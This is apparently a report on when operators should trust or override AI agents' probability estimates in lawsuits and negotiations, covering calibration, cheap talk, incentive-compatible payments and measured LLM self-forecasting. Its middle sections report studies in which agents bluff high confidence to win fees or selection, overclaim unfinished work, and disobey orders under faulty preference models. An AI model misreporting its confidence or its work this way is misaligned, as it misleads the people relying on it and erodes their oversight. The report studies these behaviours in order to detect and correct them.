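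In the lawsuit example, both conditions hold for offers between about 53,000 and 127,000. They fail outside that range because an extreme estimate is probably extreme partly because of error. If the contractor offered 150,000 and the agent valued the claim even higher, the operator should expect the claim to be worth about 143,500 and accept the offer. This is a milder version of the eggplant problem, and it is a reason for operators to set limits on deference in advance.

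### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration seems to justify accepting an agent's figures as stated, as DeGroot and Fienberg noted. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) defends deferring even to experts who are not perfectly calibrated, provided the listener doesn't know which way they err. The alternative, full Bayesian updating, would require the listener to assign a probability in advance to every report an expert might make.

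A listener who knows nothing else about the case can take the figures at face value. An operator often knows something else, and figures that are calibrated across all claims may not be calibrated across the claims that this operator doubts. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this can have strange consequences. The invented success rates below illustrate the result, with equal numbers of claims in each of the four groups.

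| | Agent gives 40% | Agent gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Operator doubtful | 10% succeed | 70% succeed |
| Operator confident | 70% succeed | 50% succeed |

The agent is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the claims in the first column and 60% of those in the second succeed. The operator's confidence is also informative, because claims in the lower row succeed more often. If the defendant offers 105,000 on each claim, which is what a claim with a 60% chance of success is worth, the operator should refuse when only one of them, operator or agent, is optimistic and accept when both are. Hardly anyone would find that rule, since it means giving up a claim precisely because both assessments are favourable.

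The theorem shows that such patterns are possible, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a remedy called *human-alignment*, under which the success rate never falls as either party's confidence rises. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the agent separately for each level of the operator's confidence, which requires operators to write down their own estimate before they see the agent's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets people learn the best decision policy more efficiently.

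A good Brier score also does not show that an operator should defer to an agent. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which a person expects an expert to have the better Brier score on every proposition, yet the expert fails even the weaker tests of deference. An agent can be more accurate than its operator on average and still make mistakes that change whether an offer is accepted.

### What the offer reveals

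The other side chose to make the offer, and its reasons may include facts that neither the agent nor the operator has. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied this problem with a takeover exercise. The target company is worth between $0 and $100 a share under its current managers, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the bidder. Only the managers know the current value, and they accept any bid above it.

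A bidder who offers $60 loses $15 on average if the managers accept. They accept only if the company is worth less than $60 to them, so the companies sold at that price are worth an average of $30 to their managers and $45 to the bidder. The bidder loses an average of a quarter of any accepted bid, so the best bid is nothing. A $60 bid looks sensible because the average company, sold or not, is worth $50 to its managers and $75 to the bidder. Collins reports in *Bounded awareness* that the MBA students who first tried the exercise tended to bid between $50 and $75. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), a later laboratory study, calls the mistake robust and persistent.

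Cautious estimates do not prevent overpaying. Thaler (1988) describes auctions of jars worth $8.00 in which the average guess of their value was $5.13 but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner is usually someone who guessed too high. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose valuations are right on average can overpay on the deals that sellers accept.

The principal in a lawsuit receives the offer, and in that position the inference is usually reversed. Suppose the company's claim is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 130,000 net of costs, so the agent estimates it at 65,000. The contractor knows the true value. A trial would cost each side 15,000, so the contractor would lose 30,000 more than the company would gain. Suppose also that the contractor will make a single offer of 75,000 whenever that is cheaper than a trial.

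The contractor then makes the offer only if the claim is worth at least 45,000 to the company. Given the offer, the claim's average value is halfway between 45,000 and 130,000, or 87,500. The company should therefore refuse 75,000, even though accepting looked better on the agent's original estimate, and on these assumptions it should hold out for 100,000. A real contractor knows less than this one, so the correction would be smaller, but a generous first offer from a well-informed opponent is still a reason to raise the estimate.

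The operator needs to know whether the agent's figure already accounts for what the offer reveals. A chess engine's evaluation does not, because it depends only on the position, which a draw offer doesn't change. A litigation agent's estimate may, if the agent revised it after reading the offer. The simplest check is to get one estimate before the agent sees the offer and another afterwards. If the two are identical, the operator should ask why. If the agent has already raised its figure, the operator should not raise it again for the same reason.

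### Good reasons to override

An operator is justified in overriding the agent when they have *private information*, meaning something the agent doesn't know, that is strong enough to move the agent's estimate past the offer. An operator who has read the same file as the agent and is just more optimistic has no private information. Overriding makes more sense than asking the agent for a new estimate when there is no time to ask or the operator cannot share the information.

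Operators can often put a monetary value on *aims the agent was not given*. Suppose the company hopes for more work from the contractor, and a trial would destroy a relationship worth 20,000. Including that loss reduces the value of continuing from 65,000 to 45,000, so an offer of 60,000 is better than continuing.

*Effects on third parties* are harder to value in money. The contractor might offer a generous sum on condition that the company keep quiet about a dangerous fault in the contractor's work. Even if the agent's estimate is right, the settlement could harm the contractor's later customers, who have no say in it. If the law or the principal's own standards rule out such a deal, a larger offer does not make it acceptable. Whether an operator may refuse it without asking the principal depends on the operator's authority.

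*Risk attitude* matters most when the stakes are large compared with what the principal owns. A common model uses the logarithm of total wealth, so that each further loss counts for more than the last. The company's claim has a 40% chance of gaining 185,000 and a 60% chance of losing 15,000, for an average gain of 65,000. Under this model, a company with 50,000 in reserve should accept any offer above about 25,000, while one with 1,000,000 in reserve should accept any offer above about 61,000. A large firm with many such claims therefore has little reason to override the agent on grounds of risk. The relevant risk attitude is the principal's, so an operator who wants a safe settlement because they fear blame for a lost trial is protecting a different interest.

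### A robot that decides whether to obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot has the same goal but has to infer the person's preferences from the orders. It represents those preferences as weights on features of each action.

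Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward a robot can expect over what it would get by obeying. They prove that a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of past orders never does worse than an obedient one, and does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage.

The result depends on the robot's model of what the person wants. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave some robots' models too many features and others too few. Robots with irrelevant extra features still did better than obedient ones, and obeyed more often than they would have with the correct features. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

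For example, if the company's agent has a model that includes money and speed but not good relations with contractors, it will interpret a low settlement with a valued contractor as impatience or a mistake. It may then recommend the wrong answer to the next offer. More examples will not help as long as the model cannot represent the missing aim.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the action it would choose after learning from each order alone matches that order. If the robot's model is correct, the two should nearly always match. If they often differ, its list of features is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this safeguard did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

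The safeguard would work poorly when the only choice is to accept or refuse. With two different options and no limits on the weights, each option is best under some set of preferences, so a single order can never reveal a missing aim. The agent would need choices among several settlements, or fixed assumptions such as that more money is better. A principal would do better to state the aims directly than to hope the agent infers them from past decisions.

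Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience while their models remain unreliable. They assume that the person always knows the true aims, so their advice supports an operator who overrides the agent because it has misunderstood what the principal wants. It gives much less support to an operator who simply rates the chance of winning higher than the agent does.

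## Theory and tests of agents that gain by sounding confident

An agent's self-assessment can be wrong because the agent misjudges its own prospects, as AI models often do. It can also be wrong because the agent, or the company that supplies it, gains from the operator's reaction. This second kind of error, *strategic miscalibration*, can happen even when the agent knows its chances exactly. A language model has no use for money, so its incentive is usually a training reward or an instruction to maximise some payoff.

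### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. An agent's statement that a claim has a 40% chance is cheap talk, while a contract clause it quotes is closer to disclosure because the operator can look it up.

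How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the interests coincide, and messages are worthless when the interests are directly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) analyses the cases in between and finds that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

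Suppose a claim is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 200,000. The agent knows the value, and the operator sets the lowest settlement the company will accept. The company does best with a minimum equal to the claim's value, while the agent does best with one 24,000 higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If the operator believed the agent's figures, the agent would add 24,000 to each one. An operator who expected this would subtract 24,000, and the agent would then gain by adding more.

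The agent can credibly convey only whether the claim is worth more or less than 52,000. The operator then sets the minimum at the middle of the range, either 126,000 or 26,000. If the claim is worth exactly 52,000, the agent's ideal minimum is 76,000, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the gap between the agent's ideal minimum and the operator's were 8,000, the agent could distinguish four ranges, and with a gap of 2,000 it could distinguish seven. With a gap of 50,000 or more, its messages would convey nothing.

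Language models seem to reveal more than this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's role. The models mostly stated the true value plus their own bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made little difference. But when told how many ranges the theory predicts, some reasoning models named the correct range in most of their messages. These models can play strategically but did not do so unprompted. An operator who knows an agent's bias may therefore be able to correct for it, at least for now.

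### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, add a fee and a reputation to this problem. In each of two rounds, a user has a task that is worth *r* if it succeeds. She can do it herself at a cost of *e*, which always works, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee *c* to try. Doing it herself earns *r* − *e*. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, delegating earns *rp* − *c* on average. She should therefore delegate when *p* is above

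*p*\* = 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*

With *r* = 100, *e* = 40 and *c* = 10, the threshold is 0.70. At that probability, delegating earns her 100 × 0.70 − 10 = 60, the same as she earns by doing the task herself.

Each task is either easy or hard for the agent, and able agents get easy tasks more often. The agent knows which kind it has and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees, which it collects whether or not the task succeeds. The user doesn't know which type she faces, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

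Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. In the last round, it has no reason to protect its reputation.

The user has to allow for these bluffs. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with an 85% chance of success, and the rest have a 15% chance. Half of all agents are honest, and the strategic ones always report high confidence. The chance of success after a high report is then about 62%. That is below the 70% threshold, so the user does every task herself and loses the benefit of delegating the easy ones. If three quarters of agents were honest, the chance would be 71%. She would then delegate after every high report, including some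 hard tasks she should have kept.

Concern for its reputation only partly restrains a strategic agent. In this example, a bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time. If one failure would end the user's trust, the agent bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than 85% as much as the next one, and on only some of them otherwise. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values future fees.

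An agent can also gain by reporting low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make a high report a better sign, because they always report high confidence on easy tasks. An agent therefore under-reports only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority, and an agent that under-reports also bluffs on some of its hard tasks.

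### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested the theory on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt described the game, called the model a strategic agent of high ability, and stated its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%. The researchers created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee. They ran each situation 20 times with an easy task and 20 times with a hard one, and obtained 3,999 valid reports.

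The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. In situations where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff, it bluffed only 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The researchers then calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so no user could recover it. A user who knew how the agent reports, and how common honest and able agents are, could recover the other 29%.

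In another test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it answered 73% correctly. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%. The gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 29 percentage points to 14, so its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell.

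The most important limit on these results is that the agent earns its fee whenever the user delegates, and only concern for its reputation discourages it from bluffing. Paying the agent only for success would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because an agent that fails 85% of the time would still earn the fee the other 15%. To remove the temptation, the agent would also have to lose something when it failed.

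The prompt also told the model that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The 56% therefore shows what one model did when its instructions rewarded bluffing, not how often deployed agents misreport. A formula stood in for the user, and nobody played the second round. The loss calculation assumes that strategic agents always claim high confidence in that round. The loss also depends on the prompt's wording, and reached 85% with the most damaging version.

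### Agents with a stake in the answer to an offer

In the company's lawsuit, the settlement corresponds to doing the task oneself, because its result is certain. If the award would be 200,000, going to trial would cost a further 15,000, and the settlement offer is 60,000, then trial is better when the chance of winning is above 37.5%. A supplier that charges a monthly fee while the claim is open gains when its agent reports a chance above 37.5%, as in the Confidence Game. A supplier that earns a fee for each closed deal gains when its agent reports a lower chance, so its agent will sound confident about the offer and pessimistic about the trial.

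An operator who knows which recommendation would benefit the agent can interpret its reports with that in mind. If an agent that earns its fee from settlements recommends refusing one, the recommendation deserves extra weight because following it would cost the agent the fee.

An agent that overstates the company's chances of winning at trial is also easier to catch than one that understates them. The company goes to trial on the agent's advice, and the lost cases accumulate as evidence against it. If the agent understates the chances, the company settles and nobody learns what a court would have awarded, so the company could accept poor settlements for years without seeing any sign that the agent was wrong.

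An agent may have a stake in a deal even without an explicit fee. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work unfinished and gave misleading reports about it. The paper suggests, without testing this, that one possible cause is training that rewards the appearance of completed work. If so, a bargaining agent rewarded in training for closing deals might learn to favour acceptance.

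### Paying for accuracy

A company could encourage honest forecasts by basing the supplier's pay on a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which rewards honesty. For example, it could pay a fixed sum minus 10,000 times the squared error of each forecast. An agent that believes *p* and reports *q* then loses 10,000 × (*q* − *p*)² on average, compared with reporting *p*. If it has no other stake, it should report *p*.

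Suppose the supplier also earns 300 if the claim continues. If the agent believes the chance is 30%, reporting 37.5% costs the supplier 56 on average but earns it the 300. The supplier gains from exaggeration up to the 37.5% threshold whenever the agent's belief is above about 20%, so the company might refuse 60,000 for a claim worth about 25,000.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a payment that cancels the forecaster's stake in the decision. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park, and the forecaster gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves to a banquet hall. The mayor can restore honesty by adjusting her payment for the kickback. Similarly, the company could deduct 300 from the supplier's payment whenever the claim continues. Boutilier shows that if the stake is only roughly known, the payment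 cannot guarantee honesty but can limit how far the forecaster will misreport. If the company's deduction were 100 too small, for example, the agent would exaggerate by at most ten percentage points.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, leave the stake in place but raise the threshold, so that the company can refuse the offer only if the agent reports at least 54.8%. An agent that believes 37.5% loses exactly 300 on average by reporting 54.8%, so an agent with a lower belief has no reason to report it. Every agent with a belief between 37.5% and 54.8% reports 54.8%, and the company makes the right decision each time, but it cannot use the reported figure for anything else, such as working out a counteroffer. The method also requires the operator to know how much the stake is worth to the agent compared with the penalty for inaccuracy, and the proof covers only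 a single decision.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which a scoring rule reduced exaggerated confidence but did not eliminate it. The experiment fixed each language-model agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the agent to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Brier scoring reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. A small exaggeration can change a decision when the honest figure is close to the cutoff.

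### When the forecast decides which outcome anyone sees

These payments depend on the company eventually being able to check every forecast, but if a forecast leads to a settlement, there is no trial to check it against. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm wrote the standard reference on this problem among economists. They showed that when a forecast determines which of several options a decision-maker takes, a scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty, even if the forecaster has no outside interest in the decision.

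Suppose the company pays the supplier 1,000 × (1 − squared error) after a trial and nothing after a settlement. If the agent believes the chance of winning is 30% and says so, the company settles and the supplier earns nothing. If the agent reports 38%, the company goes to trial and the supplier earns about 784 on average. Now suppose the company charges the supplier 1,000 times the squared error after a trial. If the agent believes the chance is 50% and says so, the supplier loses 250 on average, but the agent can avoid the charge by reporting 37%. The two schemes differ only by a fixed 1,000 per trial. That difference would not affect an ordinary forecast, but here it makes the first scheme encourage trials and the second encourage settlements.

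According to Lovén and Tarkoma, later work by Yiling Chen and colleagues found that forecasters still have reason to be honest if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company could follow the forecast 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time. It would then divide the payment after each trial by the probability it had given to choosing a trial, so the payment for a trial held against the forecast would be multiplied by twenty. The supplier's expected payment would no longer depend on the decision, and honesty would again be its best policy. A buyer with thousands of small negotiations might accept having to act against the forecast in one case out of twenty, but a company with a single lawsuit would not.

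For a single lawsuit, the company could give the supplier a small share of the consequences of refusing the offer. Suppose the supplier receives 1% of any amount by which the net result of a trial exceeds the 60,000 offer, and pays 1% of any shortfall. It gains 1,250 if the company wins and loses 750 if it does not. On average, refusing is then worth 50 to the supplier if the chance of winning is 40%, and −150 if it is 30%, so the supplier can expect to gain from refusing only when the company can. This arrangement rewards the right recommendation but not an exact probability, and a separate fee of 300 for settling would outweigh the 50 the supplier expects from refusing at a 40% chance.

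If the supplier won't accept such terms, the operator can get a second estimate from an agent whose supplier earns the same whether the claim settles or goes to trial. The second agent should work from the original documents, because the first agent's summary could carry the same bias.

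## Measurements of how well AI models judge their own chances

An agent that gains nothing by exaggerating can still misjudge its chances. Most researchers who measure this use programming, research or household tasks, because a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. A few studies cover lawsuits and other events outside the agent's control.

Many of these studies report *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts forecasts into bands, such as 60–70%, and finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. In the earlier example of twenty claims, Agent C's forecasts were 25 percentage points too high for the ten stronger claims and 40 points too high for the ten weaker ones, so its ECE is 0.325, compared with 0 for Agents A and B.

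### Four ways to obtain an estimate

The cheapest method is to ask the agent for a probability, which works with any model. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers tend to be high, round numbers and depend on the wording of the question. Answers can also shift towards what the questioner seems to want, so an operator who hopes to settle should not say so before asking.

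A second method uses *token probabilities*, the probabilities a language model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. Collecting them takes almost no extra computation, but suppliers of closed models often withhold them. They measure how predictable the wording is, which may have little to do with the chance of success. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on five open-weight models that searched the web and answered expert-level questions. The confidence that agents stated after finishing had an average AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity, a common measure based on token probabilities, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85, depending on the model and the test.

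An operator can also run the agent several times and see how often the answers agree. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and found that agreement was usually a worse guide than a single stated confidence. Checking for agreement also misses any mistake that every run makes, and different models can make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to forecast whether software fixes would work. All three predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

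Repeating a question helps expose unstable forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Asking again typically moved a forecast by about two percentage points, but 21% of DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100%.

The fourth method is to train a separate predictor on past runs and their results. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained one on the internal activity of three small coding models. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 across nine combinations of model and task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. The method needs access to the model's internals and a large set of finished cases. The study had about 1,000 database tasks with known results, and most companies will bring far fewer lawsuits than that.

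Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. An agent's success at a task is harder to predict because it also depends on a long series of actions and on how other people or systems respond.

### Forecasts before an attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes the experiment most like a decision about an offer. The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed, while declining cost nothing. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and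 one that knew its abilities perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Accepting a contract resembles refusing a settlement, because both mean giving up a certain result for a risky one.

The models' decisions were largely consistent with their forecasts of success, but the forecasts were too high. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts and so earned much more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and roughly broke even.

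By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, although it still overestimated its chances of success. Its caution offset its overconfidence, so its yes-or-no answers were more useful than its percentages. An operator should therefore record both the agent's recommendation and its estimated chance of success. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning in those that had it.

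Newer models can still be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved math problems in geometric analysis. The model listed 100 conjectures, giving itself at least an even chance of resolving each one. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model gave itself an average chance of 62% on the other 87 and resolved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored.

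The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and only 5 of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model compiled the list, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates also favours those with the largest overestimates. The same selection effect can occur when a company pursues only the claims its agent rates highly.

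Small models' forecasts of their own success may need more correction than those of large models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked agents to forecast their success at command-line computing tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 points.

### Forecasts during and after an attempt

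Offers usually arrive partway through a dispute or negotiation, so an operator needs forecasts that are reliable at that stage. In the web research tests, no method had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and none reached 0.70 even when the work was 90% complete. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to agents changing direction. In one of the three tests, 87% of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, and confidence in a search that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. The same problem could arise in a lawsuit if the company replaces one legal argument with another.

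*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better forecasts during the work. Eight recent models controlled a simulated person in a home, in tasks ranging from waving to multi-step chores. The models predicted which of a task's requirements they would meet and gave the probability that this prediction was exactly right. AUROC during the work was between 0.72 and 0.81. One likely reason is that an agent can often see whether a household task is going well, whereas a researcher may not know that a search is on the wrong track. Another is that the forecasts are easier to rank when very easy tasks are mixed with hard ones.

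*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that training taught a small model to recognise hard tasks from its first step, but that telling which attempts at the same task would fail proved much harder. A litigation agent might similarly recognise that a type of claim is weak but fail to detect that a particular claim is going badly.

In the same paper, a predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output matched or beat the trained agent's confidence in two of three environments. An operator with enough past cases can run a similar check by comparing the agent's forecasts with forecasts based only on how long each case has lasted.

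An agent's forecasts of its own success do not reliably improve as it works through a task. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through programming tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as they worked, but by similar amounts in successful and failed runs.

Misreading a single step can also distort the overall forecast. When models in the household study mistook an unchanged situation for progress and revised their forecasts, expected completion rose by 31 percentage points and forecast accuracy fell by 27. A bargaining agent that mistakes a polite reply for a concession could make a similar error.

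The table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC at each stage. For the software fixes, "during" means halfway through.

| Study | Model and task | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 0.51 / 0.71 | – | – |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, software fixes | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.42 / 0.58 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, software fixes | 0.38 / 0.64 | 0.19 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.55 |
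| Yang and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol, household tasks | 0.34 / 0.77 | 0.27 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.82 |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, household tasks | 0.34 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.72 | 0.13 / 0.81 |

The newer models score better in the household study, but the tasks are too different to show how much of the improvement comes from the models. Seeing the finished work helped the forecasts for household tasks. For software fixes, it seemed to make the forecasts slightly worse at separating successes from failures, although this could be due to chance.

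### Lawsuits, awards and prices

The outcome of a lawsuit depends on the judge and the opponent as well as on the agent's own work. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) tested a model's forecasts from the records of ordinary civil cases in state and federal courts. With three possible outcomes, the model was correct for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always naming the most common outcome. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was correct for 95 to 97% of documents, so its less confident forecasts must have been correct for less than 60%.

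An operator therefore has good reason to trust an extreme forecast from a model with a record like this. Forecasts around 40% or 60% may also be well calibrated, but the operator needs evidence of that before relying on them to judge an offer.

Winning a lawsuit often requires winning on several issues. Lin and colleagues show that accurate probabilities for each step do not determine the probability of overall success. The issues may depend on one another, and only a forecast for the whole case takes that into account. Suppose a company must win on three issues, with an 80% chance on each, an award of 200,000 and costs of 15,000. If the issues are independent, its chance of winning the case is 51% and the claim is worth about 87,000. If all three depend on whether the judge believes the same witness, the chance is 80% and the claim is worth 145,000.

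*How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) introduces a test of how well models predict damages awarded by the European Court of Human Rights, and compares them with simple alternatives such as the median award in similar earlier cases. The median gives the smallest average absolute error of any constant forecast, but the continuation value depends on the mean. If three similar cases brought awards of 50,000, 50,000 and 500,000, the median is 50,000 and the mean is 200,000. An agent tuned to minimise absolute error could therefore advise a company to accept far too little.

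*Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) predicts whether a financial dispute will settle, based on the two sides' statements. Such a prediction can help an operator judge whether a deal is likely, but not what price the other side would accept.

None of these studies measures how well models forecast an opponent's lowest acceptable price or the result of further bargaining. That price is hard to check, because a supplier who accepts 50 a case reveals only that its minimum was 50 or less. The operator can instead ask the model how likely the supplier is to accept a particular price, then make that offer and record whether the supplier accepts.

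Models can forecast some outside events well. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), leading models had Brier scores of 0.18 to 0.22 on real events, similar to those of forecasts implied by prediction-market prices, and lower calibration error than the market. However, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can earn a good Brier score when most questions have the same answer. In the cancer-trial study, forecasting the base rate every time scored 0.193, while Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored better, between 0.101 and 0.130.

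The models in that study were too pessimistic. Their average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. An operator who automatically lowered every AI forecast would have made these less accurate.

### Why calibration can fail on new cases

An agent's calibration can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the agent does not. Suppose an agent calls a claim "strong" in 80% of the cases that succeed and 30% of those that fail. If 40% of all claims succeed, the "strong" ones succeed 64% of the time. If the company starts pursuing weaker claims and only 20% of all claims succeed, the success rate of "strong" claims falls to 40%. The agent still separates good claims from bad just as well as before, but an operator who still reads "strong" as 64% will value a "strong" claim at 113,000 when it is worth 65,000.

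Harder cases can have a similar effect. Suvarna and colleagues found that agents lowered their forecasts on a harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by two or three percentage points. Tests on old lawsuits can also be misleading if the model learned the outcomes during training. Forecasts recorded before the outcomes are known avoid that problem.

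Opponents can deliberately change the odds. Suppose 40 of the 50 suppliers who call a price final mean it, and a purchasing agent learns to accept such prices. Another 50 suppliers, who would have gone lower, notice this and start calling their prices final too. Now only 40 of 100 mean it, so the agent's estimate of 80% is twice the true figure. Old records cannot correct this error, but the agent can detect it by occasionally refusing a "final" price and seeing whether the supplier lowers it.

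In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models take part in 60 debates and privately state their chances of winning after each speech. Their average confidence rose from 73% before they saw any opposing arguments to 83% at the end, and in 62% of the debates both sides put their final chances at 75% or higher. Confidence rose even when a model debated a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. The models are now old and the debates didn't involve offers, but the result suggests that reading an opponent's case may not make an agent more realistic about its chances.

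Overconfidence on both sides can prevent a settlement that would benefit both. If the company and the contractor each put the company's chance at 50%, any settlement between 85,000 and 115,000 is better for both than a trial. If each side's agent gives its own side a 75% chance, the company will demand at least 135,000 and the contractor will pay no more than 65,000.

### What recalibration can repair

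*Platt scaling* is a common way to correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. It fits a curve to past forecasts and results:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × *L* + *b*))

Here *L* is the logarithm of the stated odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the record. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is −1.5, a stated 90% becomes 40% and a stated 60% becomes 21%. The company's claim would then be worth about 65,000 instead of 165,000.

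Yang and colleagues tested this kind of correction on tasks they had not used to fit it. The ECE of forecasts made during the work fell from 0.27 to 0.05 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 0.19 to 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the cancer-trial study, Platt scaling lowered DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148. The original score was worse than DeepSeek would have gotten by always forecasting the base rate.

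As long as *a* is positive, the correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. In the household study, Gemini judged whether a step had made progress, and its confidence in those judgments had an AUROC of only 0.53. Correction cut the ECE from 0.20 to almost zero by moving every forecast close to the average success rate. The corrected forecasts were about as poor as Agent A's for telling cases apart.

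Changing the agent's instructions can sometimes improve discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before estimating whether a fix was correct. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.24 and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the rise in AUROC could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction only lowered all its forecasts, and Platt scaling corrected the calibration much better. An operator could ask a litigation agent to list the ways the claim might fail before it gives a probability.

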